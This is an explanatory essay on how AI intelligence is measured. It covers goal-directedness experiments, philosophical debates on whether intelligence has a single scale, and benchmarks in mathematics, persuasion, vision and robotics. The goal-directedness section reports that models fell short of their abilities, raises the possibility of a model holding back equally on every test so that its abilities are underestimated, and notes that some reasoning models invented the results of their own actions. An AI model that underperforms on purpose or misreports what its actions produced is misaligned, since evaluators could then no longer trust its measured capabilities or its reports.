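| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and also build the towers, despite random mishaps and distractions | The same skills, plus building a given pair of towers |
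| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All of the above |

Suppose three blocks are 6, 7.5 and 9 cm tall. Two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes 16.5 cm. The team took the errors a model makes when its only task is to measure, added similar errors to the true heights in 10,000 simulated rounds, and worked out which blocks the model would choose. If these simulated towers average 16.4 cm, which is 1.4 cm above random choice, and the model's real towers average 15.7 cm, which is 0.7 cm above it, the model's goal-directedness is 0.7 / 1.4, or 0.5.

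Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built worse towers than it could have.

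Goal-directedness scores could be higher or lower than success alone would suggest. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building towers to order but no better than the others at the whole task.

The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the team was measuring a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what it could do. The team also checked whether the models were losing track in long conversations. The Gemini models generally did better when the team walked them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation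 than when they had to manage the whole job themselves.

This is good evidence that the models weren't using their full abilities, but it doesn't fully show why. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead of the one in the prompt. The method also assumes that models use their full abilities on the small tasks. A model that held back equally on every task would look fully goal-directed, because the team would underestimate its abilities. The models are also now old, and the study left out the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

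A related trait is whether agents stay within the limits their users set. *ScopeBench* (2026) found in a pilot study that this trait, too, does not always go together with capability.

### Looking inside for the goal

A system can also fail because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings. Someone who walks the wrong way because their map is out of date is still trying to get to the station. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a wrong picture explains a model's mistakes.

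They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. The model received the full layout as text before each step. They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the layout from the first model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry and got roughly 70% of the squares right, but they usually put the goal within a square or two of its true position.

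On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the blurry map had been accurate. This suggests that many of its errors came from misjudging where things were rather than from failing to pursue its goal. But with only four possible moves, some wrong ones would fit a wrong map by chance. The team also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering the activity the probe had read, so the model may not use that map to choose its moves at all.

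In another experiment, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Judged by the first version alone, the model would have seemed to pursue the goal in its prompt flawlessly, but the second version showed that something else was influencing it.

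### Does solving problems bring feeling?

A thermostat doesn't suffer when the room stays cold. Pinker and Deutsch disagree about whether a machine that could solve any problem a person can could also fail to reach its goal without suffering.

Deutsch told Walker that an AGI would inevitably have experiences, because they come with being "general". Pinker replied that "general" might only mean a general ability to solve problems, and that there could be "no one home". Deutsch pointed to his own head and said it contained only computation. He also noted that the chip that gives the android Data emotions in *Star Trek* could contain only more circuitry of the kind Data already has.

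He argued that a universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like, including the effects of hormones and other chemicals in the brain, so it can't matter in principle whether a mind runs on cells or silicon. He also imagined someone replacing your neurons with chips one at a time, and said that you wouldn't notice.

Pinker asked how Deutsch could be so sure. He said it might feel like falling asleep, though an outside observer wouldn't notice. By the end you could have no experience at all, while your body went on talking and pursuing goals. Deutsch said this would mean there was something in addition to the computation, which is dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Pinker answered that the extra ingredient could be the physical material the brain is made of.

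Pinker's answer rebuts the charge of dualism, because brain tissue is physical. The remaining dispute is whether a simulation would reproduce feeling. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 2 really does get 4, but, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out, a computer that simulates a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Deutsch assumes that feeling is like the sum, while Pinker thinks it could be like the storm. The universality of computers doesn't settle this, because it guarantees only that the simulation will behave like the original.

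They also disagreed about ChatGPT. Both thought that shutting it down wasn't murder, but Deutsch's reason was that it isn't creative. Pinker thought it was pretty creative, and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He is right that being new proves little, but a poem also has to make sense and stay on its subject, which is harder. If Pinker is right about the poem, ChatGPT has at least some of the creativity that Deutsch takes to be the mark of a person, and Deutsch has to explain why it has no feelings.

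Pinker claims less than Deutsch here. He says only that nobody could ever find out whether machines feel, and that we would have nothing but intuition to go on. Intuition is a poor guide, as he more or less admits, because engineers can give a machine a voice and a face that affect our emotions. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after exchanging only text with it.

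## The argument that intelligence has no single scale

To find out what language models could achieve with wooden blocks, Everitt and colleagues tested estimating, planning and building separately, because a model that was good at one could be poor at another. Pinker thinks all intelligence is similarly made up of separate devices for particular domains.

People have mental devices for finding food, making friends, attracting mates and bringing up children. Pinker points out that a computer may be programmed to solve some human problems, such as recognising faces, but not others, such as attracting mates, and that it may also be programmed to solve problems people can't, such as simulating the climate. Each problem requires its own kind of knowledge, and equations for air and water don't help with recognising a face. He therefore rejects the idea of intelligence as a "boundless continuum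 of potency", and he thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence.

His conclusion that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments doesn't quite follow, because the same knowledge can serve many goals. Arithmetic helps a shopkeeper give change, a sailor plot a course and a nurse work out a dose, so a mind could pursue thousands of goals with a few dozen devices. But even a few dozen would raise the question of how to combine them in one score.

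### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

Two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, have worked out the argument in more detail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, attack what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. People who predict an "intelligence explosion" often rely on this model, because a graph of intelligence shooting upwards needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. The argument against it goes roughly like this:

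1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. Every system succeeds at some goals in some environments and fails at others. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.
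3. Abilities vary separately. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a legal chess move even if someone holds the board in front of its camera.
4. To combine abilities in one score, somebody has to sort tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. No way of doing this is the correct one.
5. Any single score is therefore arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different result.

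Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention human failings in order to correct a bias: we tend to choose tasks that people care about and then find that people do well at them. A dolphin that judged us by our echolocation would think we were stupid, and we can be just as unfair to machines. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the behaviourists, who judged animals mostly by how they behaved alone in a laboratory.

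Legg and Hutter's formula is the most serious attempt at a weighting that doesn't depend on what people care about. But its rankings can change with the choice of reference machine, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument.

The claim that abilities vary separately matters just as much. If everyone were as good at everything else as they were at mathematics, the choice of weights would not affect the ranking.

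Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to "human-level intelligence" as a standard. They say its meaning keeps shifting. For example, people regarded chess as a peak of intellect until machines mastered it. They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI needn't become like a normal person on the way to surpassing us. Chatbots are already so far ahead of us in some ways that engineers would have to make them worse to match us exactly.

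A defender of the linear model could reply that a machine that ends up above us must at some point have been level with us overall, even if its mix of abilities was different, just as every climber passes the three-quarter mark on the way to the summit, whichever path she takes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### How the weights decide the winner

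Suppose we score three systems from 0 to 100 on four facets, or kinds of ability. The scores are invented, and the last two columns combine them using different weights.

| System | Mathematics | Language | Vision | Movement | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 58.75 | 79 |
| Person | 40 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 72.5 | 62 |
| Third system | 60 | 80 | 95 | 92 | 81.75 | 74.7 |

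With equal weights, the person easily outscores the machine. If mathematics and language get 0.4 each, the machine scores 0.4 × 95 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 79 and beats the person, although neither has changed. If mathematics and language have equal weights, and so do vision and movement, the machine wins whenever mathematics and language together get more than about 63% of the total weight.

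Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how we divide up the facets. Suppose we split mathematics into arithmetic, algebra and geometry, and the machine scores 95 on each and the person 40. With six equally weighted facets, the machine now averages 70.8 and the person 61.7.

The third system leads the person on all four facets, so it beats the person whatever the weights are. Its overall lead is the weighted sum of its leads on each facet, which is always positive because weights can't be negative. It would still win if we stretched or squeezed the scale for any facet, as long as higher scores stayed higher.

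But the weights matter when we compare the third system with the machine. The third system scores higher overall with equal weights, and the machine scores higher with the other weights. The four scores therefore give a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The third system ranks above the person, but the machine has no fixed place relative to either.

But a ranking that requires a win on every facet is fragile. If we add smell as a fifth facet and the person does better at it, the third system no longer wins under all weights, because somebody could put nearly all the weight on smell. With enough facets, hardly anything ranks above anything else. If detecting electric fields counted as a facet, we couldn't say that a person is more intelligent than a fish that can do it.

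Some people accept such conclusions. The New Atlantis, discussing a similar argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, doubts that it means much to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is most intelligent. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This suggests a better rule, under which one system ranks above another if it scores higher under every set of weights a reasonable person might choose. Nobody reasonable would put nearly all the weight on detecting electric fields, so people rank above fish. The machine and the person in the table stay unranked, because a reasonable person could care mostly about mathematics and language or about all four facets equally.

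People's views of what is reasonable depend partly on their values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. They point out that one well-known framework for AGI leaves out physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should have to walk into an average American home and make coffee. The machine in the table might meet the first standard but would certainly fail the second.

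A score can still be useful when somebody has chosen the weights. A shipping company that needs to plan routes has good reason to weight mathematics more heavily than movement, and it can reasonably say that the machine is better for the job. But it would be a mistake to present the company's score as a measure of intelligence in general.

### Gardner's eight intelligences

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose book *Frames of Mind* (1983) popularized the idea that people have several intelligences. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people), intrapersonal (understanding yourself) and naturalistic (understanding plants, animals and the like). He considered these intelligences separate partly because brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others.

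According to Waterhouse's *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023), Gardner and a co-author wrote that significant correlations between the intelligences would undermine the claim that they are independent. Visser's *Beyond g* describes a study of these correlations in which 200 people took two tests for each of the eight intelligences. People who did well on the tests for one intelligence tended to do well on the tests for most of the others.

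Gardner replied that the tests all relied on language and logic. Visser and her colleagues answered that they had used nonverbal tests for most of the abilities. They also argued that what matters is whether the same people do well on different tasks, not whether a question contains words, and they asked Gardner to provide his own tests. Waterhouse reports that nobody has yet produced standard tests, which makes the theory hard to confirm or refute.

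Defenders of the theory have looked for support in the brain. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* describes how researchers matched more than 500 studies of brain activity to the eight intelligences and found patterns that fit. Waterhouse replies that no one has directly tested whether each intelligence has a separate basis in the brain, and that the brain works through networks that each serve several functions. Sorting existing studies under eight headings is weaker evidence than a direct test because the same network could appear under several headings.

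Still, abilities can be correlated without being the same. Tall people tend to be heavier, but dieting changes weight and not height. The correlations refute Gardner's claim that the intelligences are independent, but they don't show that there is only one intelligence.

Pinker's version survives this criticism because he never claimed that people's scores were unrelated. He accepts that scores on different tests share a general factor, and compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. The criticism applies more to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who cite Gardner for the claim that human skills correlate poorly. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that three different sets of tests given to people produced general factors that were completely correlated. The choice of tests may therefore matter much less for comparing one person with another than Chilson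 and Schwitzgebel suggest. Their argument is stronger when it compares people with machines, whose skills may not correlate in the way people's do.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar or strange depending on how much it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, measures only outward familiarity. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has no such needs and didn't evolve, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence we have met.

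An intelligence can be strange without being worse than ours. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates several meanings of "alien" as applied to machines, and points out that even if a machine were radically unlike us, we could still compare its reasoning, planning or learning with our own.

If a machine's intelligence is unlike ours, we should interpret its odd errors differently from a person's. A program that labels pictures may make a mistake no person would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Researchers can also make a program mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics such as Gary Marcus have taken such errors as a sign that the programs' learning is superficial. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see.

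Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a program using a different method will fail in different places. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several kinds of animal and has different strengths and weaknesses in each. People fall for optical illusions, but we don't take this to mean that they lack general intelligence.

The claim is only that odd errors on their own prove little about a system's intelligence. Mislabelling thousands of everyday pictures would be good evidence that a program's vision was poor. An odd error can also matter in practice, however intelligent the system is. A passenger can guess that a human driver will struggle in fog, but may have no idea which road sign will confuse a self-driving car.

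Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them as intelligent as people in general. A person who knows 50,000 words has probably read a lot and can follow a complicated argument, but a dictionary app contains more words and can't follow any argument. IQ tests are informative about people because people who have the abilities the tests measure tend to have others that the tests don't measure.

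For these reasons, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would stop dividing machines into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Others accept that the machines are strange but keep the label "AGI". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an article arguing that the intelligent machines Turing envisioned have already arrived, in a form "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". The two sides could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether to call it general.

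A machine's strangeness also makes it harder to judge its moral standing, meaning whether its interests count for their own sake. If intelligence itself gives a being moral standing, a machine could have that standing without thinking anything like us. But perhaps intelligence matters only because the intelligent beings we know also have feelings. A strange machine might be highly intelligent and feel nothing, so we couldn't infer feelings from its intelligence.

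In a later draft, *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel imagines AI persons who can divide and merge at will. If one of them split into a thousand the day before an election and merged again the day after, it would be hard to say how many votes it should get.

### Could one program do everything?

An argument from Deutsch seems to contradict this. He told Walker that a universal computer can simulate anything physical, including a brain, so some program must be able to do all the thinking a person does, and a single machine could run it. Universality also doesn't come in degrees. A slow universal computer can compute everything a fast one can, though it may take centuries.

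Pinker accepted that such a program could exist in theory. But a universal computer doesn't come with the ability to speak a language, drive a car or change a baby. Somebody has to program it, and Deutsch agreed that it mainly lacks the knowledge. This is why Pinker thinks no machine will suddenly become good at everything. A system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and even the internet holds a finite amount of information. He thinks people who expect more have confused AGI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and works out the entire future from them.

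Pinker also asked why anyone would want one machine for everything. We don't look for a machine that can both fly us across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery, and he saw no reason to keep hoping that ChatGPT would learn to drive. Deutsch replied that half a century ago his washing machine would have contained a circuit that could only run washing machines, but general-purpose chips are now so cheap that manufacturers just program one to do the job. Pinker said it would be unwise to play video games on that chip, and Deutsch granted that the parts that connect a computer to the world will stay specialised.

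Universality by itself doesn't refute Pinker. A phone can run a chess program, a map and a translator on the same chip, but these are still separate programs with separate knowledge, and improving one doesn't improve the others. The washing machine is a better argument because it is about cost. Engineers will build one big program if it is cheaper than hundreds of small ones.

To some extent this has already happened. The same language models can answer questions, write programs and play unfamiliar games, and nobody had to build a separate device for each. Pinker could reply that training created separate devices inside the models. He may be right, but a model with one general ability could have the same range of skills, so we would have to look inside to find out.

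### Reading the same results in two ways

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that many disputes about AI persist because researchers start from different ideas of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, so we can in principle rank them. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of creature and its surroundings, with no common standard for ranking them.

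Language models improve along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as engineers make them bigger and train them on more text. A realist sees this as steady progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees it as progress on whichever tests the researchers happened to choose. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's success in many fields as a sign that it was an early, incomplete AGI. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence, citing the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to congratulating the first monkey up a tree on its progress towards the moon.

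Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Realists may see a real leap in reasoning, while pluralists suspect that the apparent leap comes from how researchers mark the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets a mark only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the mark rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model seems to have learned arithmetic all at once, although its accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

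The two camps also interpret failures differently. GPT-4 was bad at long-term planning, and Bubeck and colleagues treated this as a missing component that engineers could add. Pluralists tend to see such failures as signs that the machine's way of working doesn't suit the task. On planning, the realists seem to have been closer to the truth, since GPT-6 Astra completed unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people usually needed. But fixing one weakness doesn't show that all the others have the same cause.

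Oldenburg and colleagues also discuss desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. In a forest, where obstacles block the way, a person does better navigating by landmarks. A realist can say that both methods solve the same problem of finding a path. Pluralists reply that the ant and the person don't share a problem, and that we only describe them as if they did.

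That reply goes too far. We can release an ant and a person a hundred metres from home, first in a desert and then in a forest, and see how often each gets back. If the ant does better in one place and the person in the other, neither is the better navigator overall, but we have still compared them on each terrain.

Full pluralism has another problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every way of coping that works counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word becomes uninformative. Pinker avoids this, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel, by defining intelligence the same way for all systems, as requiring the use of information to reach goals. They deny that there is a single scale, but they can still say that a fern isn't intelligent and that the machine in the table is better than the person at mathematics.

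Experiments could test part of the disagreement between realists and pluralists. Researchers could give a language model extra training only in mathematics, then test whether it also improved at unrelated tasks, such as working out why a character in a story is angry. Realists should expect a broad improvement and pluralists a narrow one. Scaling laws can't settle the question because engineers usually enlarge the model and add text of every kind at the same time, so its scores would rise on all kinds of tasks whichever side was right.

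## Where current systems are strong and weak

Researchers can measure a machine's different abilities without settling whether intelligence is one capacity or many. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for two of OpenAI's models. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the skill of its thinking, and it scores systems by how close they come to that standard.

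### A profile in ten parts

Hendrycks and colleagues divided thinking into parts using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology. The theory draws on more than a century of studies in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. It sorts human abilities into broad ones, such as visual processing, and narrower ones within them, such as finding a path through a maze by eye. Most IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some extent.

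The team chose ten broad abilities, listed tasks for each, and weighted each ability at 10% of the total score. Many of the tasks are simple, such as judging whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or recalling the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
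| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Engineers work around the memory problem by having a model reread a lot of text each time, such as all the files of a large program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They expected the workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

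In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories gets nine points towards AGI for its speed, but he doubts that anything unable to retain what it learns is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

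The profile also understates how uneven the machines are. Ten points for mathematics means that GPT-5 can match a highly proficient adult in arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A model that could also do original research would still get ten. The scores are more than a year old, though researchers still rely on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, uses them to represent the leading AI. For newer systems, we have to look at separate tests of each facet.

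### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026.

The same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved math problems, of which Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the ones that he thought especially difficult and interesting. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

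The two scores are compatible because the FrontierMath problems had known answers, whereas nobody had solved any of the 68. Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours and proved another in 16, which is a low score on the test but one that few mathematicians could match.

The test also requires more than a mathematician usually has to do. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find the right idea and run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

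When Epoch AI gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, it solved three more problems, for five in all, but the attempts cost over $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but proved another in only one of three, so a single run can misrepresent what it can do.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month.

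According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and he called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". When OpenAI announced ten new results from Astra in August 2026, Bloom called them "big news", although none had been peer reviewed yet. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, thinks such models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research, according to Quanta Magazine.

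We can't judge a system's reliability from its successes alone. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many other major problems it had tried without success. It called for a test on a fixed list of open problems in which every failure counts. Epoch AI's 3% comes from such a test, but the count of 17 leaves out failed attempts by everyone else.

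### Language

Models have scored so well on reading and writing tests that comparing them with ordinary adults is no longer very informative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with experts in persuasion.

In the first of four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points further each group of human persuaders moved people than the control conversation did, and how many points more the AI moved them. The last row comes from a second experiment.

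| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try. They voted on which issues to use, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They then used more facts and wrote longer messages, but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

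The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and made it wait as long as a person would, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much information the AI can convey in a few minutes. But even the restricted AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who had trained specifically to beat it.

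One experiment measured AI's persuasiveness by how much money people donated, which addresses the common criticism that test scores don't carry over to real life. The AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. However, the fundraisers had to work by text, and much of their usual skill may lie in their voice and manner. Persuasion is also only one use of language, and it doesn't show that a speaker is right.

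### Vision

Most image tests for AI also reward knowledge, since it is easier to identify a building in a photograph if you have read about it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *BabyVision* to test vision on its own. Its 388 questions draw on children's textbooks and developmental tests, and need almost no reading or general knowledge. The tasks include finding which of several tangled lines leads to a particular bin, counting the blocks in a pile, and choosing which of several nearly identical shapes fits a gap.

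Sixteen adults, all with degrees, averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. It did especially badly at counting the blocks in a pile, which it got right 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes.

The team also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the leading models scored far below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school and the test was short, so the comparisons with specific ages are tentative. The gap between the models and the adults is much more certain.

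Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. A person follows a winding line with their eyes, but a model describes it in words like "it curves down and forms the outermost path", which don't contain enough detail to tell one line from another when they cross. In one example, the model switched lines at a crossing and so matched a plastic cup and an apple core to each other's bins.

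Newer models do better. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, November 2026) reported results for four Chinese models. The team also tried letting the models enlarge parts of the picture.

| Date | Model | BabyVision score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open-source model tested | 22.2% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 34.4% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
| November 2026 | Average of four newer models | 40–64%, depending on the type of question |
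| November 2026 | The same four with AllSpark's zooming method | 51–90%, depending on the type of question |

In January, earlier models from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families had scored between 12% and 22%, though the Kimi model was small. Following lines was still the weakest skill in November, even with zooming.

AllSpark also used the Qwen model to look for the cause. Before a model can reason about an image, it cuts the image into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. Very fine patterns fade in this process. But the model also fails to use some of the information that survives. AllSpark tested this with images of 6 to 20 objects in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple program that read the tokens could always recover the right number. The model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten objects, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never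 with more.

Enlarging part of an image helps by spreading the objects over more tokens, but it can also make it harder for the model to tell where that part belongs in the whole picture. When AllSpark showed the model an enlarged detail together with the whole picture, the model located the detail correctly 72% of the time, compared with 40–58% when it was shown the enlarged detail alone. The zooming method therefore always shows both.

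### Movement

Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their ten abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory abilities among the sixteen in one version of the theory Hendrycks and colleagues started from, and their AGI score omits all six.

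*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice. It proposes a generality score in which sensory and motor ability counts for half and all other abilities together count for the other half. A machine that had every other ability in full but couldn't sense or move would score 50%. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the same machine might score close to 100%.

Movement should count as part of a machine's intelligence, because poor hands and cameras are not the only reason robots fail. People can do a lot with the same equipment. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, software had to control a simulated two-armed robot through 50 household chores. People steering the same robot had already recorded examples of all 50. The winning software scored 26%, counting partial credit. Since the body was the same, the difference must lie mostly in the control, which is as much a part of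 the mind as planning a route.

In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that a wheeled robot with two arms could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen in training, although it often made mistakes. Robotics has no shared benchmark like FrontierMath, and laboratories mostly test their own robots on their own chores, so success rates are hard to compare. The April 2025 result is old for this field and may well understate what robots could do by late 2026.

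### Why the profile is uneven

The simplest explanation is that models are good at tasks they have seen many examples of. GPT-3 had already learned from text equivalent to about 10,000 years of speech. Physical Intelligence's model learned household chores from about 400 hours (less than three weeks) of recordings of robots moving around homes, along with other kinds of data. People have written down their thoughts for thousands of years but have kept no such record of the forces their fingers apply when they hold a wet plate.

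Basic vision probably has a milder version of the same problem. The internet is full of pictures, but their captions usually only name what is in them. Hardly anyone describes the path of one line through a tangle, because any reader who can see the picture can follow the line.

Models also do better when a program can check their answers. An engineer can give a model a million mathematics problems, let it try each one many times, and train it on the attempts that worked, without anyone reading a proof. After training, the model can keep trying until a proof checker such as Lean accepts its proof. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models are also very persuasive, and no program can check whether a message will change a stranger's mind.

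Physical action is also hard because it happens in real time. When a glass slides off a table, it hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Astra needed 15 hours for one of its Erdős problems and could abandon as many bad ideas as its budget allowed, but a robot that has broken the glass can't try a different grip. Speed was also one of GPT-5's weak areas, with a score of only three out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that it was slow at tasks with images or sound and often took a long time when it reasoned before answering.

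The uneven scores are consistent with Pinker's claim that intelligence is a collection of separate devices, but also with a single general learner that has had much more practice with proofs than with handling wet plates. Similarly, a child with one good memory who studies only French will be good at French and bad at German. To tell the two possibilities apart, we would have to give the models comparable practice in each facet and see whether the gaps remained.

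### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was that natural selection refined our ancestors' seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, until they felt effortless. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so we are bad at it, and because we find it hard, we think it is more demanding than it is.

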